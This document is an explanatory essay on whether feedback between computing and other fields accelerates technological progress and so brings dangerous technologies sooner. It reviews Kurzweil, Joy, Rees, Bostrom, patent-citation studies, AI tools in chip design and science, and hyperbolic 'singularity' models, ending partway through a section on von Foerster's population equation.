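# Does Faster Technological Progress Bring New Threats Faster? Feedback Between Fields and the Arrival of Dangerous Technologies

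## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some technologies let people cause a kind or scale of harm that nobody could cause before. Nuclear weapons are the usual example of such a threat-creating technology, and a virus engineered to spread faster and kill more people would be another. The claim is that these technologies will arrive at shorter and shorter intervals because technology as a whole advances faster and faster. Since about 2000, a few writers, including an inventor, a software engineer, an astronomer and a philosopher, have argued for all or part of this claim.

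The argument has three steps. First, computing and other fields speed each other up. For example, faster computers help chemists find new materials, which are then used to build even faster computers. Second, technological progress as a whole accelerates as a result. Third, technologies that create threats arrive in proportion to overall progress, so doubling its speed doubles the number that arrive each year. People often also conclude that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely in total, not just sooner, but that doesn't follow from these three steps alone.

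### Where the argument can break

Each link in the argument could be false even if the others are true. Technology could accelerate without any help between fields if governments and firms hired more researchers every year. Past acceleration is therefore weak evidence of spillovers, in which an advance in one field causes progress in another.

Spillovers can also be large while the overall pace of progress stays the same. Suppose better computers make every chemist twice as productive while the remaining problems of chemistry become twice as hard. Chemists would then find new compounds at the same rate as before. In a reader's comment on the economics site Econlib (2005), the economist Barkley Rosser made the related point that doubling the rate of innovation need not double the rate of productivity growth if research yields less and less per unit of effort. He thought the figures fit this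 explanation, because the number of patents had accelerated for several decades while productivity growth had changed little.

Whether faster progress brings threats faster is just as uncertain. Inventing ten times as many phone apps and battery chemistries would greatly accelerate progress but might bring no new way of killing people. The risk researchers Justin Shovelain and Alexey Turchin built a mathematical model on the assumption that threat-creating technologies are a fixed share of all new technologies (the proportionality assumption). But that share might rise or fall. Even if threats arrive twice as fast, the total risk also depends on how long each danger lasts and what protection arrives alongside it.

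### Feedback, and what counts as acceleration

Positive feedback means that a process's output increases its own later rate. Compound interest is an everyday example, because the interest is added to the capital and then earns interest itself. In technology, engineers use today's computers to design the next ones.

Positive feedback is different from ever-faster growth, though people often confuse the two. In a simple model, the level of some technology, A (say, the number of calculations a dollar buys), improves at a speed of k × A^φ, where k is a constant and φ measures how strongly the level already reached helps further improvement. Any φ above zero is positive feedback. The table gives the year in which A reaches each level for three values of φ, with k set so that the first doubling always takes four years.

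| Level of A | φ = ½: doubling time lengthens | φ = 1: doubling time constant | φ = 2: doubling time shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 17.7 | 12 | 7 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 45.0 | 20 | 7.75 |

The middle column shows steady exponential growth. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives an infinite level in year 8. No real technology can reach an infinite level, so such a curve can describe progress only for a limited period, until materials, money or ideas run short.

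Whether steady exponential growth counts as "acceleration" depends on the measure, because its percentage rate stays constant while the absolute gain rises each year. If a new threat appears each time capability doubles, the growth in the middle column brings one every four years indefinitely. If a new threat appears for every fixed amount of capability added, the number per year doubles every four years. Threats arrive faster and faster under both assumptions only if the doubling time shrinks.

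### Risk per year and risk in total

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, H, and the probability of a catastrophe within the period is 1 − e^(−H).

If the hazard rate is 1 percent a year for 50 years, H is 0.5 and the probability that the civilization ends is about 39 percent. This is less than 50 percent because a civilization can end only once, so the risk in the fortieth year matters only if it has survived the first thirty-nine. Over a century the same hazard rate gives a probability of 63 percent, and over a thousand years it leaves almost no chance of survival. Because even a low constant rate is eventually fatal, a civilization must bring its hazard rate down towards zero to last.

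If faster progress doubles the hazard rate to 2 percent a year and the dangerous period still lasts 50 years, H rises to 1 and the probability rises to 63 percent. If faster progress also shortens the dangerous period, H may not rise at all. Whether H rises depends largely on whether risk builds up with time spent at a level of technology (state risk) or with each advance to a new level (step risk).

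### From Kurzweil to Rees

The best-known version of the idea of general acceleration comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes technology as an evolutionary process with two feedback loops. People use the methods of one stage to create the next, and they put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argued that a new method then takes over and growth continues.

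Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. Over sixteen years, doubling every two years multiplies speed per dollar by 256, compared with about 40 at the older three-year pace.

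Kurzweil claimed that the rate of progress in technology as a whole was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A constant ten-year doubling would give nearer 15,000; the higher figure presumably reflects his claim that the acceleration is itself accelerating. These numbers are much less well supported than the computing series. Anyone can look up a machine's speed and price, but Kurzweil's unit for general progress, the "paradigm shift", depends on which events the historian decides to count.

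Kurzweil was mostly an optimist. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met him in the autumn of 1998, read part of his forthcoming book and was alarmed. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) accepts much of Kurzweil's forecast and considers the dangers that follow from it. The essay describes feedback between fields in both directions. Joy wrote that the big advances in information technology come from physical scientists. He expected the new field of molecular electronics to keep computers improving at the same rate for another 30 years, making machines in 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. People would then combine this computing power with the physical sciences and new knowledge of genetics.

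Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) and robotics more because of the kind of weapons they could produce than the number. Engineered organisms and tiny robots could copy themselves, unlike bombs. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. For estimates of the risk, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance" of coming through.

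Joy's timetable has not held up well. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years. In 2008 *Wired*, the magazine that had published his essay, reported that none of his three technologies had reached the level his scenario required, and by 2020 nobody had built an assembler. Computers improved enormously over the same period, but this did not produce assemblers on schedule, which is evidence against any simple version of the first link. It is weaker evidence against Joy's point about access, which does not depend on the date.

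An official version of the claim that progress in one field speeds progress in others appeared in 2002, in a study Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited for the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. The study had the hopeful purpose of finding out how the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science might enhance human performance. People who fear acceleration and people who want it can both accept that fields speed one another up.

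A year later Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, restated the warning for a wide public in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003). He imagined ordinary citizens with the destructive capacity that only the leaders of nuclear superpowers had held in the twentieth century. If millions of people had that capacity, one person's irrationality or error would be enough to cause catastrophe. He doubted that the world would reach that point, because such an unstable situation might collapse first. But he thought that long before then, millions of people would be able to cause an event as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the day.

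In the book that accompanied the essay, Rees put the odds that present civilization would survive the century at "no better than 50-50", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's review. If the risk is spread evenly from 2003 to 2100, the hazard rate is at least 0.7 percent a year. Rees did not derive the odds from a model, so they are best read as one well-informed man's judgment. The reviewer in The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* considered them eye-catching but not much more than a guess.

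### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Joy and Rees wrote about particular technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized their concern in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey balls are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* gives oral rehydration solution, which has saved millions of people from diarrhoeal disease, as an example of a white ball. Its example of a grey ball is nuclear fission, which led to both power stations and the Hiroshima bomb. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot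 un-invent what they have invented.

To illustrate a black ball, he imagines a world with one fact of physics changed, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the imagined world, secrecy would eventually fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and governments could not remove all the glass and metal. A few people would use the device to destroy cities, and this would continue until society either came under extreme surveillance or fell apart.

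*How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe's shorter version for general readers, describes two routes to catastrophe besides easy destruction by individuals. A weapon that let a state destroy its rival without fear of retaliation would tempt each side to strike first. If the climate were far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, millions of drivers and electricity users could ruin civilization without meaning any harm. The longer paper adds a technology whose hidden danger is discovered only when someone tries it.

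A black ball does its damage only under a certain condition, which is easy to leave out when retelling the argument. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly breaking the law, countries have no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems when vital national interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would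 be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

On its own, the urn metaphor implies that faster progress brings a black ball sooner without changing the risk per invention. Suppose that one ball in a thousand is black and people draw ten a year. The hazard rate is then about 1 percent a year, and the chance of having drawn a black ball after 50 years, or 500 draws, is about 39 percent. If people draw twenty a year instead, the hazard rate doubles, as the proportionality assumption implies, because the calculation holds the share of black balls fixed. The chance after 500 draws is still about 39 percent, but those draws now take 25 years.

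Drawing faster can raise the total risk only through something outside the drawing itself. One candidate is Bostrom's idea that vulnerabilities open and close. A dangerous discovery opens one, and a later technology may close it by making protection affordable, so the order and spacing of the draws matter. The time that governments have to act also matters, and Bostrom and van der Merwe are pessimistic on this point because the world has managed only limited disarmament after more than half a century of obvious nuclear danger.

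### The argument in its shortest form

*Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (Schiffer, 2022) contains perhaps the most compact statement of the case that speed itself is dangerous. Existential risk here means threats to humanity's survival. A quantum computer calculates with the laws of quantum mechanics, and it should be far better than any ordinary computer at simulating molecules. On an ordinary computer, the work of describing a molecule exactly grows exponentially with the molecule's size. A large quantum computer would avoid that growth, so chemists could test reactions and materials virtually where they now need slow and costly experiments. An advance in computing would then spill over into chemistry, medicine and materials at the same time.

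From there the general argument takes two steps. The first, which Schiffer takes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, is that existential risk from human activity is already unsustainable, meaning that if it stays at its present level, there is a significant probability that humanity will go extinct. The second is that anything that speeds up technology across the board, without an equal improvement in the world's ability to govern it, therefore increases the risk. The same two steps would apply to AI, or to any other tool that makes research in general faster, as well as to quantum computers.

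Schiffer also acknowledges that faster simulation would have benefits. It would help researchers find vaccines and medicines, and perhaps catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It could also let them study dangerous viruses without handling live ones that might escape. He adds that halting technology would itself be a risk, because only technology can protect humanity from asteroids and other natural dangers. But he argues that the risks should count for much more than the benefits, because humanity can't try again after extinction. That argument is reasonable when the benefit is cheaper materials, but it doesn't address vaccines, which could themselves reduce the risk of extinction.

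There is also a gap between the two steps, because showing that the risk is too high doesn't show how a change of speed would affect it. If most of the danger came from threats that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, a civilization that developed better protection sooner might face less total risk than one that took longer. Schiffer's conclusion also requires that acceleration bring new dangers faster than it brings the means to control them. He covers this with the proviso about governance. His argument depends mostly on this proviso, which he supports with a judgment that learning to control technology responsibly could take decades.

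## Do computing and other fields speed each other up?

Schiffer's quantum computer would let chemists test reactions without a laboratory, which is a one-way spillover from computing to chemistry. It becomes part of a loop only if some of the new chemistry helps engineers build better computers, adding to the original advance in computing.

The total gain depends on how much of each advance returns to computing. Suppose computers improve by 10 percent, and the chemistry and materials science they make possible later improve computers by another 3 percent. If each later gain also returns 30 percent, the next rounds add 0.9 percent and then 0.27 percent, and the total comes to about 14.3 percent. A loop that returns a share r of each advance multiplies the first advance by 1/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink and the total has no limit. A documented path back to computing shows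 that a loop exists, but if r is small, the loop barely changes the speed of progress.

### New ideas from old ones

One general reason to expect spillovers is that inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. The railway, for example, combined the steam engine with the wagonway. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models this process and compares it to an agricultural station crossing plant varieties. A new idea in any field therefore gives every other field something new to combine.

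The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950 and 1,000 give 499,500. If every pair were useful and took no time or effort to try, progress would accelerate extremely quickly.

But somebody has to test each pair of ideas. Imagine an institute that can test 500 pairs a year and finds that one in a hundred works. With 10 ideas, it tests all 45 pairs in about five weeks and is then held back by a shortage of ideas. With 100 ideas it has about ten years of work, and with 1,000 it has about a thousand years of work. In both of these cases it makes about five useful discoveries a year, because it can't test any faster. The main conclusion of *Recombinant Growth* is that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones.

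This makes computing a special case. Once testing limits the institute's yearly output, another thousand ideas from botany or metallurgy won't increase it. Computers can still increase it by using simulation and search to speed up testing and better predict which pairs to test first.

Even unlimited testing might not produce ever-faster growth. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones models researchers who can pick the best of all possible combinations of ingredients, or recipes. If very good recipes are rare enough, the value of the best one grows only with the logarithm of the number tried. For example, a hundred ingredients, each either in or out, make about 10^30 recipes. If recipe values follow an exponential distribution, the best is worth about 70 times the average. Two hundred ingredients make about 10^60 recipes, and the best is worth about 139 times the average, so squaring the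 number of recipes only doubles the value of the best one. Under these assumptions, an explosion in the number of recipes produces steady exponential growth.

### What patents reveal about spillovers

Patents offer a way to test whether progress in one field helps another, because each patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) applied this test to 1.8 million US patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to measure how heavily each field drew on every other field, and after how many years. They then combined these measurements with the number of patents produced in the fields each one drew on to predict how many patents it would produce between 1995 and 2004. In the main version, they left out a field's citations to itself, so that the predictions relied only on patents in other fields.

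Between 1975 and 1984, for example, inventors patented at about the same rate in chemical coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology. The nuclear field drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, and coatings drew a similar share from a miscellaneous group of chemical technologies. Over the next decade, patenting grew much faster in the chemical group than in electrical measurement. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

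Across 36 fields, the predictions explained 55 percent of the variation in patenting. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because large fields tend to stay large and to have large neighbours. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field only with its own long-run average and removed the ups and downs common to all fields, the share fell to 14 percent. The effect was still substantial, since a field predicted to produce 10 percent more patents than usual produced about 8.5 percent more. With several hundred narrower classes, the increase was only 3 to 4 percent.

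Such a correlation could also arise if demand from a growing field sped up progress in the upstream fields that supply it. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this by making the same prediction from downstream fields, and found that upstream progress explained most of the correlation. Their result held when they dropped any single field, but not when they dropped all the computer and communication fields together. This fits the idea that computing was an unusually large source of spillovers, but it might also mean only that the computing boom supplied most of the useful variation in the data.

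*Innovation network* (Kerr 2016) found that an advance can strongly affect nearby disciplines but rarely affects distant ones. Most citations stayed within the same field, and the link between upstream and downstream patenting was robust only for a class's ten most important sources. "Computing and other fields" is therefore too broad a description, since computing may speed up electronics a great deal and dentistry hardly at all.

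Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, set themselves a harder task, which was to predict changes in the growth of patenting rather than its level. They used almost 10 million US patents from 1836 to 2017 in about 650 fields. In their model, a field i gains knowledge at the rate

θ_i × R_i^α × ∏_j K_j^(β W_ij)

where R_i is the research effort in the field, K_j is the stock of knowledge in field j, and W_ij is the share of its citations that field i gives to field j. The constant θ_i allows for some fields being easier than others, α measures the payoff to research effort, and β measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more.

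Pichler and colleagues illustrate the model with two fields. Research effort grows by 2 percent a year in one and 5 percent in the other, and α and β are both ½. Without links, knowledge in each field grows at the same rate as its research effort. If each field draws equally on both, the links raise growth in the slow field to 2.75 percent and lower it in the fast one to 4.25 percent, because the fast field now depends partly on a slower one. If research effort in the slow field then grows by 4 percent a year instead of 2, growth in the fast field rises from 4.25 to 4.75 percent, even though its own research effort grows no faster.

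To test the model, researchers fitted it to data up to 2002 and forecast patenting in each field from 2003 to 2017. They compared the result with a standard forecast that used only the field's own history. When they gave the model the actual later growth of a field's neighbours, its error was on average 28 percentage points smaller than the standard forecast's. A real forecaster can't know that growth, but even without it the error was on average 20 points smaller. The forecasts improved for 63 percent of fields and got worse for the rest. Progress in neighbouring fields is useful for prediction, but it is far from a reliable guide to any one technology.

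The estimate of β matters more for the question of acceleration. If all fields grow together, β plays the same role as φ in the formula k × A^φ, so doubling times shrink only if β is above 1. Pichler and colleagues estimated it at 0.85 from yearly growth rates and 0.94 from ten-year ones. Feedback this strong multiplies the effect of growing research effort by 1/(1 − β), or about 7 to 17 times, but it can't sustain even steady exponential growth if research effort stops growing. The true value could be lower, because a change in patent law that raised filings in many linked fields at once would look like a spillover. The estimate also includes what each field gains from its own past work.

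*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) analysed the text of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021. It found that a burst of innovation in neighbouring fields affects a field fairly quickly, while stronger links between fields take longer to have an effect, but that effect lasts longer.

*Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou, Pugliese and colleagues, 2018) looked for sets of patent classes in which every class receives knowledge from another class in the set, so that progress can circulate in loops. At the start of the period, classes outside these sets had on average half as many patents as classes inside them, and by 2011 they had a tenth as many. This is the most direct patent evidence of loops, but it doesn't prove that the loops caused the growth, because a class with many patents also has more chances to be cited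 and so to end up inside a loop.

All these studies rely on patent counts, which give a patent for a better bottle cap the same weight as one for the transistor. Pichler and colleagues also used a fixed list of fields, which leaves out entirely new fields, and a new kind of threat may well come from one of those.

### How much other fields owe to computing power

Patents don't measure how much computers themselves contribute. To estimate that, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records of performance and computing power in two games and three practical fields. The last two columns of the table give the share of variation in performance that computing power explains, first across the whole record and then for changes between consecutive observations.

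| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Whole record | Changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, three days ahead | error smaller by ⅓ °F | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 18% |

The large numbers should be read with some caution, because computing power and performance both rose for decades, and any two things that rise together will correlate. Comparing only the changes in each avoids this problem, but most of the links then become much weaker. For forecasts of weather four to seven days ahead, the links are too weak to distinguish from chance. Thompson and colleagues reply that this test is too strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Some of the samples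 are also tiny. The protein figures come from five systems, and the oil figures come from one company, after the researchers rejected data from three others.

The method also can't separate the effects of faster machines from those of better software, since people wrote better programs as the machines improved. Better software can make a large difference. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov, which IBM needed a supercomputer to do a few years later.

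Researchers ran a cleaner test for protein folding, using the same program with different amounts of computing. In the paper's regression, ten times the computing added only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100 (the text says 3 to 8 percent, which looks like a mistake). If the regression figure is right, most of the 6.7 points in the table came from new methods that needed big computers, rather than from the computers alone.

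There is still good evidence that computing causes some of the improvement. The US weather agency, NOAA, tests whether a computer twice as fast would improve a forecast by running a larger calculation for twice as long on a machine it already has. If the forecast improves, the result supports the request for a new computer. Weather agencies and oil companies have also spent large sums on supercomputers, which they would probably not have done without some benefit.

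In all five fields, performance improved by a fixed amount each time computing power grew tenfold. NOAA's computing power grew by about 48 percent a year, or tenfold every six years, which implies that its three-day temperature forecasts got better by about a third of a degree every six years. Exponential growth in computing therefore improved forecasts at a steady rate, not an accelerating one. If computing power grew more slowly, forecasts would improve more slowly too.

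### The route back through chip-making

Advances in other fields help computing most clearly when they improve chip manufacturing, which draws on optics, chemistry and materials science. Better weather forecasts, by contrast, don't make computers faster. The most advanced chip-making machines combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers. Inside, a laser vaporizes droplets of molten tin to produce extreme ultraviolet light, and exceptionally smooth mirrors focus the light in a pattern on a silicon wafer. Chemists have to supply a coating for the wafer that records details of the pattern a few billionths of a metre across.

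Chipmakers need computers at almost every stage. Light blurs as it passes through the machine that prints the circuit pattern, so engineers calculate how to distort the pattern in advance to make it come out right on the wafer. Chip designers have relied on software for decades because nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand. Each generation of computers helps to make the next. Nobody has a good measurement of r, the share of an advance in computing that comes back this way.

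### The bomb and the computer

Funding can also complete a feedback loop between fields. During the Second World War, the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic general-purpose computers, to calculate artillery firing tables. But the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised both the ENIAC project and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using it first for hydrogen bomb research. In the winter of 1945 to 1946, ENIAC ran calculations to help determine whether such a bomb would ignite.

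The physicists had to follow heat, radiation and nuclear reactions through material that changed completely in less than a millionth of a second. ENIAC could handle only a simplified version of the problem, and the results were too encouraging. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett did a more thorough calculation by hand, which suggested that Edward Teller's design would fail. Further work on ENIAC confirmed this. Ulam and Teller found a better design in 1951, and physicists used several early computers to help work it out. The United States tested it in November 1952, producing an explosion equivalent to about 10 million tons of TNT.

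By then the weapons laboratories wanted faster machines than anyone sold. Los Alamos had built its own computer, MANIAC, modeled on one that von Neumann's group designed in Princeton, partly with military money. In the mid-1950s the Livermore laboratory ordered a computer called LARC from Remington Rand, and Los Alamos ordered one called Stretch from IBM. Stretch was much slower than IBM had promised, and the company lost money on it. But IBM reused many of its ideas in the System/360, the family of business computers it announced in 1964.

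The laboratories remained important customers. Los Alamos received the first Cray-1 supercomputer in 1976. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, it paid for a series of record-breaking machines to simulate the tests instead. Livermore's El Capitan, which became the world's fastest ranked computer in November 2024, mainly runs such simulations.

This is a complete loop, in which computers helped create a new threat and the threat then led to funding for better computers. Work on the bomb also sped up other sciences. To track neutrons through a bomb, Ulam and von Neumann developed the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer from many random trials. Chemists, engineers and banks now use it every day.

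The size of the loop's effect is less certain. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 after doing most of its calculations with teams of people and desk calculators, so electronic computers probably made the weapon arrive sooner rather than making it possible. In the other direction, businesses and the US air-defence system also wanted faster computers in the 1950s and would have paid for many of the same improvements. Commercial buyers have since come to account for a larger share of demand. El Capitan runs on processors from AMD, which sells mostly to businesses and consumers.

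### AI that designs chips and runs data centres

AI has recently begun to contribute more directly to computing by helping to design chips. Google trained a program called AlphaChip to place a chip's components one at a time, rewarding it for good final layouts. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the program produces layouts in hours that would take people weeks or months. Google has used it for every generation of its own AI chips (TPUs) since 2020. But researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that older methods often did better in their tests. Google replied that the researchers hadn't trained the program properly.

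AlphaEvolve, which the laboratory announced in May 2025, works on computer programs more generally. According to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a user supplies a problem, a first solution and a way of scoring solutions. A language model proposes hundreds or thousands of changes, a separate program scores them, and the model starts the next round from the best ones. This is recombination with automatic testing, and it works only where a computer can do the scoring.

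The first results were real but small. One AlphaEvolve program schedules jobs in Google's data centres and saves an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide (Tech Brew, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) said that another change made an important calculation in its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut their training time by 1 percent. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing ordinarily improves by about 48 percent a year. At that rate, a 1 percent saving is worth about nine days of normal progress.

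A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs and had proposed a circuit that engineers built into the next generation. In two days the system also found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The chip-making company Substrate used it to make its lithography calculations several times faster. These examples establish a path from AI back to the machines that run it, but they all come from a company describing its own product. The company also doesn't say how much sooner the new chips will be ready, which we would need to know to estimate r.

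### Does AI speed up the laboratory?

The same company reports that AlphaEvolve has also helped other sciences. It improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. It found circuits for simulating molecules on Google's quantum processor that have a tenth of the previous error. Schiffer's argument relies on this kind of work. The software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to run a common type of molecular simulation about four times as fast.

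If simulation takes up a quarter of the time in a drug discovery project, making it four times as fast shortens the project by only about 19 percent. The rest of the time goes to making and testing the compounds, which are hard to speed up with software.

Controlled studies would be stronger evidence than company reports, but MIT has disavowed the best-known one. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, reported that a large company had given its materials scientists an AI tool in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

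In December 2025 OpenAI reported a narrower experiment, in which its GPT-5 model suggested changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA and people at the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio carried them out. The best version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure from the same amount of starting material. This direct comparison makes the result better evidence than a before-and-after story. But the experiment measured the yield of one step, and most biologists already get enough copies from the usual method, so their projects would finish only slightly sooner.

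*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI use across science as a whole, covering 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Some of this gap may exist because ambitious and well-funded scientists take up new tools first, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds scientists up.

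The same study found that AI use was associated with a fall of about 4.6 percent in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22 percent fall in their engagement with one another's work. This is probably because AI works best where data is already plentiful, which draws scientists towards established questions. In Weitzman's terms, they may be testing more combinations of fewer ingredients. That could raise output for years, since testing is the usual limit, but leave other fields with less new material to build on.

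## Has technological progress as a whole been accelerating?

The second link of the argument concerns the speed of technological progress as a whole, which nobody can measure directly. People who say it is accelerating may mean that inventors produce more new technologies each year, that existing technologies improve by a larger percentage each year, or that output per person grows faster.

These measures can give different answers for the same period. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1870s. Starting from $10,000, that rate adds $200 in the first year and about $1,450 a year a century later, so the yearly gain rises sevenfold while the percentage stays the same. Whether threats sped up over that century depends on whether they follow the percentage or the yearly gain. The proportionality assumption concerns the number of new technologies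 a year, which is the hardest of the three to measure because people disagree about what counts as one technology.

Growth in world output per person has sped up over the long run, though not steadily. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated in *The World Economy* (2001) that output per person grew by about 0.5 percent a year from 1820 to 1870, 1.3 percent from 1870 to 1913 and 2.9 percent from 1950 to 1973. After that, growth fell back to about 1.3 percent. These figures include growth from adopting existing technology as well as from invention, since a country that builds its first steel mills grows quickly without inventing anything.

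### Counting turning points

The boldest case for long-run acceleration covers 40,000 years. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev divided that period into four stages, from hunting and gathering to computing, and split each stage into six phases. They treated the start of each phase as a major technological transition and defined the speed of progress as one divided by the length of the phase. By this measure, the speed rose from one transition per 10,000 years in the first phase to one per 3,000 years in the fourth.

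They found that the speeds fit the equation

y = C/(t0 − t)

where y is the number of transitions per year, t is the date and C is a constant. At the date t0, called the singularity, the formula gives an infinite speed. The fit has an R² of 0.99, meaning that the curve accounts for 99 percent of the variation. If C is 2, there is one transition per thousand years when t0 is 2,000 years away, one per century when it is 200 years away and one per decade when it is 20 years away. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and it matches the case of φ = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Using past transitions alone, Grinin and colleagues put t0 in 2018.

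But they chose the transitions using their own theory of history, in which every stage has the same six phases in nearly the same proportions. The first phase, for example, always takes up 28 to 33 percent of its stage. The phases are therefore not independent measurements, and most of the acceleration comes from the lengths of four stages. In an interview with IQ.HSE, a magazine of the HSE University in Moscow, Korotayev gave these lengths as 30,000 years, 9,400 years, 525 years and 135 to 160 years. The last figure is a forecast, because that stage began only in 1955.

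Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, also analysed a list of 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, that the forecaster Theodore Modis compiled and Kurzweil used. A hyperbola with C = 2.054 and a singularity in 2029 fits this list with an R² of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for an exponential curve.

A historian who habitually chose more milestones from recent times would get almost the same curve. Suppose the milestones are 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, each half as old as the one before. The gap after each milestone is half its age, so the speed always comes out as 2 divided by the age. That is a hyperbola with C = 2 and t0 in the historian's own lifetime, so a historian who chose milestones this way in 1900 would have found a singularity around 1900. The milestones on Modis's list are, on average, a little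 less than half as old as the ones before them. He has three in the twentieth century and none between 19,200 and 11,000 years ago, when people may have invented just as much that nobody wrote down.

Korotayev's best answer to this is that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list at about the same time, from entirely different sources and without knowing of Modis's, and that it gives a singularity in 2027. This rules out copying, but both men could still have recorded recent events in more detail. The lists also agree much better about the curve than about the events, since only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. That pattern is easier to explain if the compilers introduced the spacing between milestones.

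A different count gives the opposite trend. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner divided several thousand innovations from a published chronology by world population and found that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873. But the number of threats would depend on the total number of innovations, which can rise while the rate per person falls.

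Korotayev interprets the singularity as the point where acceleration gives way to slower growth, so he doesn't expect infinite speed either. He told IQ.HSE that the world has already passed this point. He expects another wave of acceleration in the 2030s, led by medicine for ageing populations, and then a lasting slowdown from about 2106, give or take 20 or 30 years.

### The equation that reached infinity in 2026

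Another hyperbola has already met its date. In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". It became something of a sensation, according to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. Von Foerster's group had collected 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years and found that they fit

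N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In most species, crowding increases competition and slows growth. The group suggested that humans were different because they could communicate and join forces against nature, so that a larger population might be better at feeding itself and grow faster still.

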